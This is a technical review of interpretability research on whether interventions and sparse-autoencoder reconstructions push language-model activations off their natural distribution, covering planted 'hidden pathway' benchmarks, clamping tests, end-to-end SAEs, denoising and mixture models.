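$$a(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(u^\top \tilde{x} - b\big), \qquad b = \max_{x \in \mathcal{D}} u^\top \tilde{x} + \delta$$

Here $u$ is a direction, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of all prompts in the benchmark, and $\delta$ is a margin of 0.05 to 0.8 natural standard deviations. The unit is silent on every prompt because its threshold is above the highest natural value, so the model's ordinary answers don't change. If an intervention pushes the input past the threshold, the unit fires and shifts the answer. Liu and Chen planted 24 such units at a time, in four versions:

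- **Silent:** new units that influence the output directly.
- **Hijack:** units that drive one existing neuron.
- **Distributed:** units that drive 64 existing neurons.
- **In-range:** units that drive 128 existing neurons, but never push any of them outside its natural range, so that only the combination of values is unusual.

They then ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations. Some replaced the whole activation with one from another prompt, and others added a difference between class averages, at up to five times its normal size. The rest used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that copying the value along it changes the answer as intended. In one form of DAS, they excluded the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal.

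An intervention succeeds if the model gives the other class's answer. Liu and Chen reran each intervention with the planted pathways switched off and labelled a success "wrong-mechanism" if it disappeared.

### Distance fails among the successes

They scored each possible warning sign by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Below 0.5, genuine successes tend to score as more suspicious than wrong-mechanism ones.

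On the gender task, nearest-neighbour and local PCA distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model and every kind of pathway, so wrong-mechanism successes were often closer to natural activations than genuine ones were. Neither distance scored above 0.62 on any task. Reversing the measure wouldn't fix this, because the scores for subject–verb agreement fall on both sides of 0.5, and a researcher studying an ordinary model wouldn't know whether to reverse it.

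Liu and Chen suggest that planted pathways let small, typical-looking changes flip the answer, while the natural mechanism often needs a larger push. In an invented example, suppose interventions move activations by anything from 0 to 12 units, all equally likely. A move of 6 units is enough to flip the answer through a hidden pathway, and 10 units would flip it through the natural mechanism alone, so moves between 6 and 10 succeed through the wrong mechanism. Distance separates these moves from all other interventions with an AUROC of 0.75, because most of the others are short moves that change nothing. When they are compared only with the genuine successes, the AUROC is 0, because every genuine success moves the activation farther.

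The real results show a milder version of the same reversal. When Liu and Chen included failed interventions and used the two distances to detect interventions where the pathways supplied more than half of the decision margin, the distances scored 0.53 to 0.84. Distance therefore helps somewhat in detecting whether a hidden pathway is active, but not in deciding which successful experiments to trust.

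Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.28 to 0.82 among successes, and Grant and colleagues' procedure ranged from 0.23 to 0.87, so neither is reliable. Nadaf's reward-lens software has a related problem. Its distance threshold flags practically every activation, and it labels a flagged patch pernicious if the patch changes the output by at least 10% of the original difference between the two runs. The label therefore depends almost entirely on effect size, and a patch that works through the natural mechanism also has a large effect.

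### Clamping the later layers

Liu and Chen's alternative, called Hidden-Pathway Contribution, examines what happens after the intervention. For each later feedforward neuron, they record the range of values it takes on natural prompts that lead to the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then repeat the intervention while clamping every neuron to its range, layer by layer. If $\mathrm{LD}$ is the difference between the model's scores for the two answers and $\mathrm{LD}_{\Pi}$ is the same difference after clamping, the contribution is

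$$\mathrm{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{sign}(\mathrm{LD})\,(\mathrm{LD} - \mathrm{LD}_{\Pi})\big)}{\mathrm{median}_{x \in \mathcal{D}}\,|\mathrm{LD}(x)|}$$

If the typical natural margin is 4, and clamping reduces an intervention's margin from 5 to 1, the contribution is 1. In the small circuit, clamping would return unit 3 to zero and lower the score of $[1, 0, 0.8, 0]$ from 0.45 to 0.25, but it would leave the harmless $[1, 0, 1.2, 0]$ unchanged.

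The table gives AUROC among successful interventions. "Visible" covers the silent, hijack and distributed pathways, which push individual neurons out of range. The last column shows a variant that first moves each layer's activity to a flat patch fitted through its 30 nearest natural neighbours and then clamps it.

| Model and task | Nearest neighbour, visible | Clamping, visible | Clamping, in-range | Projection and clamping, in-range |
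|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, gender | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, agreement | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.50–0.53 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.60–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
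| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.22–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Clamping scored 0.82 to 1.00 on visible pathways, but Liu and Chen designed those pathways to produce the activity that the test detects. In the silent version, clamping practically switches off the planted units, and Liu and Chen obtained the labels by switching those units off. They therefore treat these scores as a sanity check.

On the in-range pathways, which are the harder test, clamping did poorly except for GPT-2 on agreement. Projection helped in most other cases, but no method was reliable for Qwen on the gender task.

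The scores also depend on how the results are combined and on the hardware. The table averages over separate configurations, but when Liu and Chen pooled the GPT-2 gender results, clamping scored only 0.68 to 0.77 on visible pathways. Rerunning one GPT-2 configuration on a different GPU reduced wrong-mechanism successes from 246 to 66 and clamping's score from 0.86 to 0.76.

### Results for unmodified models

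Liu and Chen also applied the test to the four models without planted pathways. They counted a success as relying on unnatural activity if its contribution exceeded 1, meaning that clamping removed more than a typical natural margin. For ordinary patching, average differences and unrestricted DAS, at most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 and the Pythia models met this criterion, and none in Qwen did.

Restricted DAS gave a different result in Qwen, where some of its successes relied on out-of-range activity. When Liu and Chen excluded only the strongest component of the activations and the direction that ordinary DAS had found, none of the 2,232 successes in Pythia-6.9B relied on such activity. In Qwen, 49 of 154 successes on subject–verb agreement did, and 47 of 155 did when they excluded four components. On the gender task, the share was 12–14%. All the Qwen cases involved the prompt's final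 token at layer 20, and they drove normally active neurons beyond their usual range instead of activating silent ones. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates, because clamping can overstate a pathway's importance if later layers react to the clamping.

The low rates elsewhere don't rule out hidden pathways. In models with planted pathways, the same criterion detected 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes when the pathways were visible, but at most 2.6% when they were in-range. If 3% (about 67) of the 2,232 successes in Pythia-6.9B had relied on in-range pathways, the criterion would have detected only one or two.

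Clamping also covers only feedforward neurons at the final token, so it can miss effects that pass through attention. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found such effects in unmodified models. They compared DAS directions with whole-state patching, which copies the entire activation from another prompt. At most sites inside the network, the DAS direction changed the output more than whole-state patching did. It also changed the output, mostly by small amounts, at sites where whole-state patching had no significant effect. These small effects came largely through changes in attention weights.

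Most of this excess comes from the usual DAS training loss, which keeps rewarding a larger effect on the output. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of whole-state patching, most of the excess disappeared. Liu and Chen's benchmark shows a similar tendency. When they trained DAS on models with visible pathways, 81–100% of its successes on the gender task depended mainly on those pathways.

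### What carries over to SAE reconstructions

The benchmark's interventions were all meant to change the model's answer. None was an SAE reconstruction, which is supposed to leave the answer unchanged when substituted. The AUROC values for distance therefore don't transfer to reconstructions. They measure how well distance separates interventions that flipped an answer for the right reason from those that flipped it for the wrong one, whereas any flip caused by an unedited reconstruction is a failure. The low scores also seem to arise because genuine flips require large changes to the activation, and reconstructions have no obvious counterpart to this.

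The high rates of pathway use under DAS don't transfer to SAEs either. DAS can find a hidden pathway because its training rewards any direction that produces the desired answer. Ordinary SAE training doesn't reward activating a silent unit. End-to-end SAEs are a possible exception, since they train on the model's output and might learn to match it through pathways the model doesn't normally use.

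Averaging makes one kind of hidden pathway less likely. Suppose a unit reads the activation directly and is silent on every natural activation $x_i$, so that $u^\top x_i \le b$ for all of them. For any weighted average with non-negative weights $\alpha_i$ that sum to one,

$$u^\top \Big(\sum_i \alpha_i x_i\Big) - b = \sum_i \alpha_i \big(u^\top x_i - b\big) \le 0$$

The unit therefore stays inactive on the average too. If an SAE's decoder returned exact conditional means, its reconstructions could not activate such a unit, even if they were atypically short. They could still turn off natural pathways, as the midpoint $[0.5, 0.5, 1, 0]$ did in the circuit. The guarantee is limited because transformers normally rescale the activation before it reaches a unit, and later layers receive something other than an average of natural inputs. Trained SAEs also make errors that averaging doesn't explain.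 For example, the reconstruction $[1, 0, 0.8, 0]$ isn't an average of the circuit's natural activations, because they all have a third entry of 1.

Activations equally far from the manifold can have different effects, so neither a small nor a large distance shows whether later layers use only their natural pathways. This applies to reconstructions too, because it follows from the circuit, not from the benchmark's scores. The benchmark is more relevant to experiments that edit latents before decoding, because those, unlike reconstructions, are meant to change the output. Even there, it suggests only that researchers should not use distance alone to decide which successes to believe.

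Researchers could quite easily adapt the clamping test to reconstructions by recording each later neuron's range on ordinary text, substituting reconstructions, and comparing the KL divergence with and without clamping neurons to those ranges. If clamping removed much of the divergence, unnatural activity would be a likely cause. If it removed little, lost information would be more likely, though in-range combinations and attention could still be responsible. Planted pathways would provide a check with known answers. Running the same reconstructions with the pathways on and off would show how often ordinary SAE errors activate them, and whether errors from SAEs with higher explained variance do so less often.

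## Attempts to keep decoded activations on the manifold

Researchers have tried to make decoded activations less disruptive by training SAEs to preserve the model's output, cleaning up activations with a generative model, adding the reconstruction error back, or replacing the dictionary with another method. Most of these remedies improve the model's predictions or make steering work better. Evaluations focus on these improvements, so the claim that the decoded vectors also became more typical is usually an inference. When Gurnee tried the simplest remedy, rescaling each reconstruction to the length of the original activation, GPT-2's output became slightly worse.

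### Training on the model's output

An end-to-end SAE learns from the effect its reconstructions have on the model. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, insert the reconstruction during training, run the remaining layers with their weights frozen, and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL} + \varphi \lVert z \rVert_1$$

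Here KL is the divergence between the model's outputs with and without the substitution, and $\varphi$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. No term compares $\hat{x}$ with $x$.

They trained such SAEs on GPT-2 small, with 46,080 latents each. At the same L0, the end-to-end SAEs raised the model's loss less than 45% as much as ordinary SAEs did. The table compares three SAEs from the middle of the model that raise the loss by similar amounts. The last is a variant also trained to match the activations at later layers.

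| Training target | L0 | Latents in use | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation (ordinary SAE) | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

An SAE reconstruction can preserve the model's output while changing how the model computes it. In Grant and colleagues' three-unit circuit, an end-to-end SAE could decode the natural activation $[1, 0, 1, 0]$ as $[0.5, 0, 0.25, 0]$. Units 1 and 2 then output zero, while unit 3, which outputs zero on every natural activation, outputs 0.25. The score is still 0.25, so the KL divergence is zero. But the whole score now comes from a hidden pathway, and the squared error is 41% of the activation's squared length.

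Braun and colleagues were worried about this possibility, and two of their results are consistent with it. Their output-trained SAE caused much larger squared errors at every later layer than the ordinary SAE, although both raised the loss equally. Output-trained SAEs that started from different random seeds also learned very different latents, which suggests that many sets of latents can produce the same output through different pathways. Neither result proves that the model used hidden pathways. An SAE that drops information irrelevant to the next token would also cause large errors at later layers, because the information would be missing there too.

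The variant adds a penalty for changing the later layers. If the SAE sits at layer $l$ of a model with $L$ layers, and $a^{(k)}$ and $\hat{a}^{(k)}$ are the activations at layer $k$ without and with the substitution, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL} + \varphi \lVert z \rVert_1 + \frac{\beta}{L-l} \sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \big\lVert \hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)} \big\rVert_2^2$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of the added term. With this loss, the errors at later layers became nearly as small as the ordinary SAE's, and different seeds again led to similar latents. The error where the SAE sits was still larger than the ordinary SAE's, which is unsurprising because the sum starts one layer later. A vector could therefore be atypical where it enters the model and look ordinary a few layers on.

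Lee and Heimersheim extended the errors of both kinds of end-to-end SAE beyond their actual length. The KL divergence stayed low until the perturbation was about 50 units long and then rose sharply, whereas for ordinary SAEs it rose steadily, close to the covariance-matched baseline. Training seems to have found directions in which errors have little effect up to a certain distance, but not beyond it. If the errors lay entirely in directions that don't affect the later layers, the KL divergence would have stayed low at any length.

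A path between two natural activations can also have little effect on the output at first and then change it abruptly, when it crosses from one plateau to another, so the sharp rise doesn't show that the reconstructions are off-manifold. The curves do make a low KL divergence harder to interpret, because the output depends strongly on how far the vector has moved. To find out whether the reconstructions are typical, a researcher would have to compare them with natural activations at the layer where they are inserted.

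### Brief fine-tuning and adapters

End-to-end training is slow, because every step runs the language model. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on squared error as usual and used the model's output only for the last 25 million tokens, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big)$$

He reset $\alpha$ at every batch to the ratio of the squared error to the KL divergence, so the two terms in the loss were always equal. This closed 20–50% of the gap between the model's loss with the SAE and without it. On Gemma-2-2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training at three of four sparsity levels, but did worse at the fourth, with only 20 active latents.

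The squared-error term matters for typicality. When Karvonen fine-tuned on KL divergence alone, the model's loss on new text was practically the same as with both terms, but the squared error was significantly worse. Keeping both terms stops the reconstructions from drifting away from the originals without hurting performance, but it doesn't ensure that they become more typical than they were before fine-tuning.

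Fine-tuning also had uneven effects on the latents. On SAEBench, it raised ReLU SAEs' scores on concept detection and the "Paris" and "Tokyo" editing test but lowered their scores on removing spurious correlations. The changes for TopK SAEs were smaller and less consistent.

One of Karvonen's side experiments bears more directly on why reconstructions do harm. He left the SAE as it was and trained a small correction to its output:

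$$\hat{x}' = \hat{x} + UV\hat{x}$$

The matrices $U$ and $V$ restrict the correction to a few directions, and it achieved about 60% of the improvement from fine-tuning. Since $\hat{x}'$ depends only on $\hat{x}$, the correction can't restore information the SAE lost about the text. Some of the original damage must therefore have come from how the model processed the reconstruction rather than from missing information.

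*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) provides similar evidence by keeping the SAE fixed and adapting the language model to it, with small trainable matrices added to the layers after the SAE. With SAEs from Gemma Scope, this closed 30–55% of the loss gap. The reconstructions were no more typical than before, since the vectors had not changed, but the later layers had adapted to them.

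This is what one would expect if later layers struggle with atypical input, but adapting the model could also lower the loss when reconstructions are typical. Suppose an SAE merges several French cities and always decodes them to a natural activation for Lyon. The original model would confidently continue as if the text were about Lyon. An adapted model could learn that this activation now means "some French city" and spread its predictions accordingly, which would lower its loss.

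When Chen and colleagues inserted seven SAEs at once into Llama-3.1-8B, the loss was 7.83 nats, and adapting the model reduced it to 2.78. The lower loss would be useful for circuit analysis, but the circuits would belong to the adapted model. A researcher would still have to show that the original model works the same way.

### Giving thin directions more weight

Whitening might reduce errors along low-variance directions because, as Simon and colleagues point out, it makes these directions count as much as high-variance ones in the squared error. In the earlier two-axis example, a 1-unit error along the thin axis, which is ten standard deviations, would add 100 to the squared error, compared with only 0.01 along the wide axis, so training would strongly discourage it.

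This benefit depends on whether researchers compute the error before or after undoing the whitening. Saraswatula and Klindt describe computing it after, so the SAE works with whitened activations but its errors count at their original size. By that description, the thin-axis error adds only 1 to the loss, as it does without whitening. Whitening still improved concept detection from 0.754 to 0.809, which may be because it made training easier. The small drop in explained variance reported earlier therefore doesn't show the effect of training on the whitened error, and their results don't show whether reconstructions strayed less along thin directions.

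### Denoising

Luo and colleagues use their diffusion model to move unusual activations back towards the natural distribution. The method copies a technique for making edited images look realistic. It takes an activation, which the researcher may already have steered, and processes it as follows:

1. Rescale each coordinate with the mean and standard deviation of natural activations.
2. Mix the result with an equal amount of random noise, so that $z = 0.5\,v + 0.5\,\epsilon$.
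3. Ask the diffusion model for the direction from activation to noise, and take a small step the opposite way.
4. Repeat until no noise should remain. Their settings divide the path into 19 steps.
5. Undo the rescaling.

A higher proportion of noise makes the correction stronger, because the diffusion model can replace more of the vector, but it preserves less of what the researcher put in.

An idealised case shows what the procedure does to different errors. Suppose the rescaled activations follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$ along some axis, and the diffusion model has learned it perfectly. A value $v$ along that axis then becomes

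$$v' = (v + \epsilon)\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + 1}}$$

where $\epsilon$ has a standard deviation of 1. Along a thin axis with $\sigma = 0.1$, a value of 1, which is ten standard deviations out, becomes 0.1 on average, with a random spread of 0.1. The result looks natural. Along a wide axis with $\sigma = 10$, the procedure multiplies the value by 0.995 and adds about 1 unit of noise, a tenth of the natural spread. A value of 50, five standard deviations out, would stay about that far out.

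At this noise level, denoising corrects SAE errors along thin directions and barely changes values along wide ones. But it also replaces almost all the information in natural values along the thin axis with noise. Contraction along wide axes would mostly remain. If the variance along an axis with $\sigma = 10$ had fallen by 10%, it would still be 9.9% too low after denoising.

Luo and colleagues first applied the procedure to unsteered activations of Llama-3.1-8B and substituted the results into the model. The loss rose by 0.0513, compared with 0.1976 for an SAE from Llama Scope. In the instruction-tuned version, on which neither the diffusion model nor the SAE was trained, the loss rose by 0.0860 with the diffusion model and 0.2224 with the SAE. Luo and colleagues suggest that the SAE's reconstructions are further off the manifold because the SAE trades accuracy for sparsity.

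The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the two methods also pass on different amounts of information. In a Llama Scope SAE with 131,072 latents and an L0 of 50, the choice of active latents conveys at most about 640 bits, plus a few bits for the value of each. If the variances of the rescaled activations follow the power law used earlier for illustration, the noisy copy conveys roughly 1,100 bits, so the denoiser may simply receive more information about the original. Its output also doesn't come with a short list of active concepts, because it starts from a noisy copy of the full activation.

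A more informative experiment would pass the SAE's reconstructions through the denoiser, which Luo and colleagues did not do. The procedure adds no information about the text and destroys some. If the model's loss still fell, some of the original damage probably came from the reconstructions being off the manifold. A rise in loss would be hard to interpret, because the noise could have outweighed any benefit.

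### Steering with denoised activations

One experiment combined the denoiser with SAE steering. It used 500 latents picked at random from the Llama Scope SAE, added each latent's decoder direction to the activations at ten strengths, and generated continuations for five instructions per latent. Another language model scored the text from 0 to 2 for fluency and from 0 to 2 for how well it matched the latent's description. Stronger steering usually improves the match but makes the text less fluent. With denoising, the text matched the description better at the same fluency.

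Luo and colleagues conclude that some steering fails because the steered activations are off-manifold, and not only because the decoder direction does not match the latent's description. Heavily steered models often repeat a phrase endlessly, however, and random noise could have helped by changing the activations at every token and so breaking the loop. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In a related experiment, Luo and colleagues steered Llama-3.2-1B towards positive sentiment, and diffusion models with more training gave better results with the same amount of added noise.

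They did not report how typical the steered activations were after denoising. The Fréchet distances discussed earlier are for vectors that the diffusion model generated from pure noise. Denoising a steered activation starts from that activation instead, and it helped most when the steering vector was longer than the average activation. In the normal example, denoising leaves a large displacement along a wide axis almost unchanged. It has to leave some of the displacement, or it would remove the steering too. The better trade-off is good evidence that denoising removes something harmful, but the denoised vectors may not be ones the model would produce without steering.

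### Adding the error back

Researchers can avoid the effects of decoding by keeping the reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$ and adding it to the SAE's output. The sum $\hat{x} + e$ is exactly the natural activation $x$. Karvonen reports that Marks and colleagues did this in their 2024 work on circuits, where the error is an extra node beside the latents.

Adding the error back restores the activation exactly for any SAE, however bad. If an SAE always outputs zeros, its error is the whole activation. The model's unchanged output therefore doesn't measure how much the latents explain. Karvonen notes that the error node is often among the most important contributors to the behaviour under study, and Chen and colleagues describe the resulting circuits as less interpretable. If an error node accounts for half of an effect, the researcher knows where that half passes through the model but not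 which concepts it involves.

Error terms also help when a researcher edits latents. If latent $i$ changes by $\Delta z_i$, the edited activation is

$$x' = x + \sum_i \Delta z_i\, d_i$$

The reconstruction error cancels out of the formula, so only the edit determines how far $x'$ is from a natural activation. Without the error term, the edit would start from $\hat{x}$, and $x'$ would contain both the reconstruction error and the edit.

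The edit can still produce an unnatural vector, because the error was computed for the original latents and may not fit the new ones. Suppose a concept has a value of 10 whenever it is present, but shrinkage makes the SAE reconstruct it as 9, so the error term holds the remaining 1. Setting the latent to zero removes the 9 and leaves the concept at 1, a value that never occurs naturally. Without the error term, the concept would be removed completely, but all the other reconstruction errors would return. Removing one latent from a group that normally cancels out, as in Delisle and Tan's SAEs, also leaves an unnatural remainder, with or without the error term.

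When an experiment uses SAEs at several layers, an edit at an early layer changes the activations that later SAEs receive, so the researcher must also choose how to handle the later errors. If the researcher recomputes each error from the changed activation, the reconstruction and error still sum exactly to that activation, but some of the edit's effect passes through the errors and goes unexplained. If the researcher keeps the errors from the original run, all the changes have to pass through latents, but each later layer then combines a new reconstruction with an old error, which the model may never do naturally.

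### Tying decoder directions to the data

An ordinary decoder direction can point anywhere. Archetypal SAEs restrict it to the convex hull of the data, the set of all weighted averages of real activations:

$$d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j, \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1$$

Constraining each decoder direction to be an average of activations the model has produced rules out directions with no connection to the data. But the SAE still multiplies these directions by its latents and adds them up, and the sum can fall outside the convex hull of those activations.

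In the evenly spread example with 4,096 dimensions, natural activations are about 64 units long, give or take 0.7, and any two are nearly perpendicular. Suppose two decoder directions are natural activations. If both latents equal 1, the reconstruction is 90.5 units long, far above the natural range. If both equal 0.5, the reconstruction is the average of the two activations and lies in the hull, but it is only 45 units long, far below the natural range.

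Forcing the latents to sum to one would keep every reconstruction in the hull. The guarantee about silent units described earlier for conditional means would then apply, even after a researcher edited the latents, as long as they still summed to one. Constraining the directions alone does not guarantee this. Reconstructions could still contract even if the latents summed to one.

### Modelling regions instead of directions

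Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, replace the dictionary with a model of the activations' distribution. Their mixture of factor analysers divides activation space into up to 32,000 overlapping regions. Within region $k$, it describes an activation as

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \epsilon$$

where $\mu_k$ is the region's centre, $W_k$ holds ten directions in which activations in that region vary, $z$ gives the position along them, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. Both $z$ and $\epsilon$ follow normal distributions. Training on 100 million activations adjusts the regions to make those activations as probable as possible.

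The resulting explanation is short. It gives the activation's region, such as one for film genres, and its position within that region. By the researchers' measure, interpretable parts made up 96% of these decompositions on average, compared with 29% for SAEs. The model assigns a probability density to any vector, so it could also be used to score reconstructions or edited activations.

The table shows the mean squared error per coordinate. The last column is for a cruder method that replaces each activation with the nearest of 32,000 centres.

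| Model and layer | SAE | Mixture, 8,000 regions | Mixture, 32,000 regions | Nearest centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 0.592 | 0.896 | 0.800 | 1.104 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 4.595 | 4.678 | 4.477 | 5.966 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.066 |

Shafran and colleagues write that SAEs have the lower error in every setting, but the largest mixture has a lower error than the SAE at two of the four layers. The result for layer 8 of Llama is suspicious because even the nearest of 1,000 centres gave an error of only 0.007, a third of the SAE's. The SAE may have received activations on the wrong scale, or a few massive activations may dominate its average. At the other three layers, the largest mixture's error ranges from slightly below the SAE's to about a third above it.

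The mixture models the distribution of activations, but its reconstructions are not typical of that distribution. It reconstructs an activation from the average of the positions $z$ compatible with it and leaves out the noise $\epsilon$. Reconstructions from one region therefore lie on a flat ten-dimensional patch, while Gemma's natural activations scatter around that patch in all 2,304 dimensions. Averaging also reduces the reconstructions' spread within the patch. If a region has a single direction of length 3 and the noise has a variance of 1, natural activations have a variance of $9 + 1 = 10$ along that direction, while reconstructions have a variance of 8.1.

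A researcher could correct this by drawing $z$ at random from the compatible positions and adding random noise. The reconstructions would be typical according to the mixture, but they would have a higher squared error and would differ each time the same activation was reconstructed. The mixture could still reconstruct rare activations badly, because it assigns every activation to the best available region, even if the activation resembles none of them.

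### Steering towards a region

The mixture also permits a different kind of steering, which moves an activation part of the way to a region's centre:

$$x' = (1 - \alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\mu_k$$

Adding a decoder direction can push an activation arbitrarily far, whereas moving it toward a centre can't take it past that centre. Shafran and colleagues tested 250 random centres and 250 random SAE latents in each of four layers, using a score that combined concept and fluency. The median score for centres was roughly double that for latents on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, except in layer 8.

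The gain came mainly from higher concept scores, whereas damage from unnatural activations should mostly reduce fluency. This suggests that the gain has a cause other than activations staying nearer the manifold. The edit also removes a fraction $\alpha$ of the original activation, and Lee and Heimersheim found that such subtraction tends to enlarge the effect on the output. Steering the same distance towards another natural activation would be a useful control.

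### Training for typicality directly

A more direct approach would add a typicality term to the SAE's training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 + \beta\, d^2$$

Here $d^2$ could be the Fréchet distance between a large batch of reconstructions and a reference set of natural activations. As in the earlier rescaling example, this should reduce accuracy only slightly where the code retains some information about every direction.

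The term would be riskier where the code has lost a direction entirely. An ordinary decoder is deterministic, so it could restore the missing variation only by deriving it from unrelated latents. Tilting many decoder directions slightly might reproduce the right variance along the lost direction, but each reconstruction would have an arbitrary value there. A researcher who then edited one of those latents would also change that value, and might mistake its effect on the model for the effect of the concept the latent represents.

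The density from Shafran and colleagues' mixture would be a poor substitute for $d^2$, because rewarding high density draws reconstructions towards the centres of regions and worsens the contraction that squared error already causes. A typicality term has to penalise reconstructions for varying too little as well as too much.
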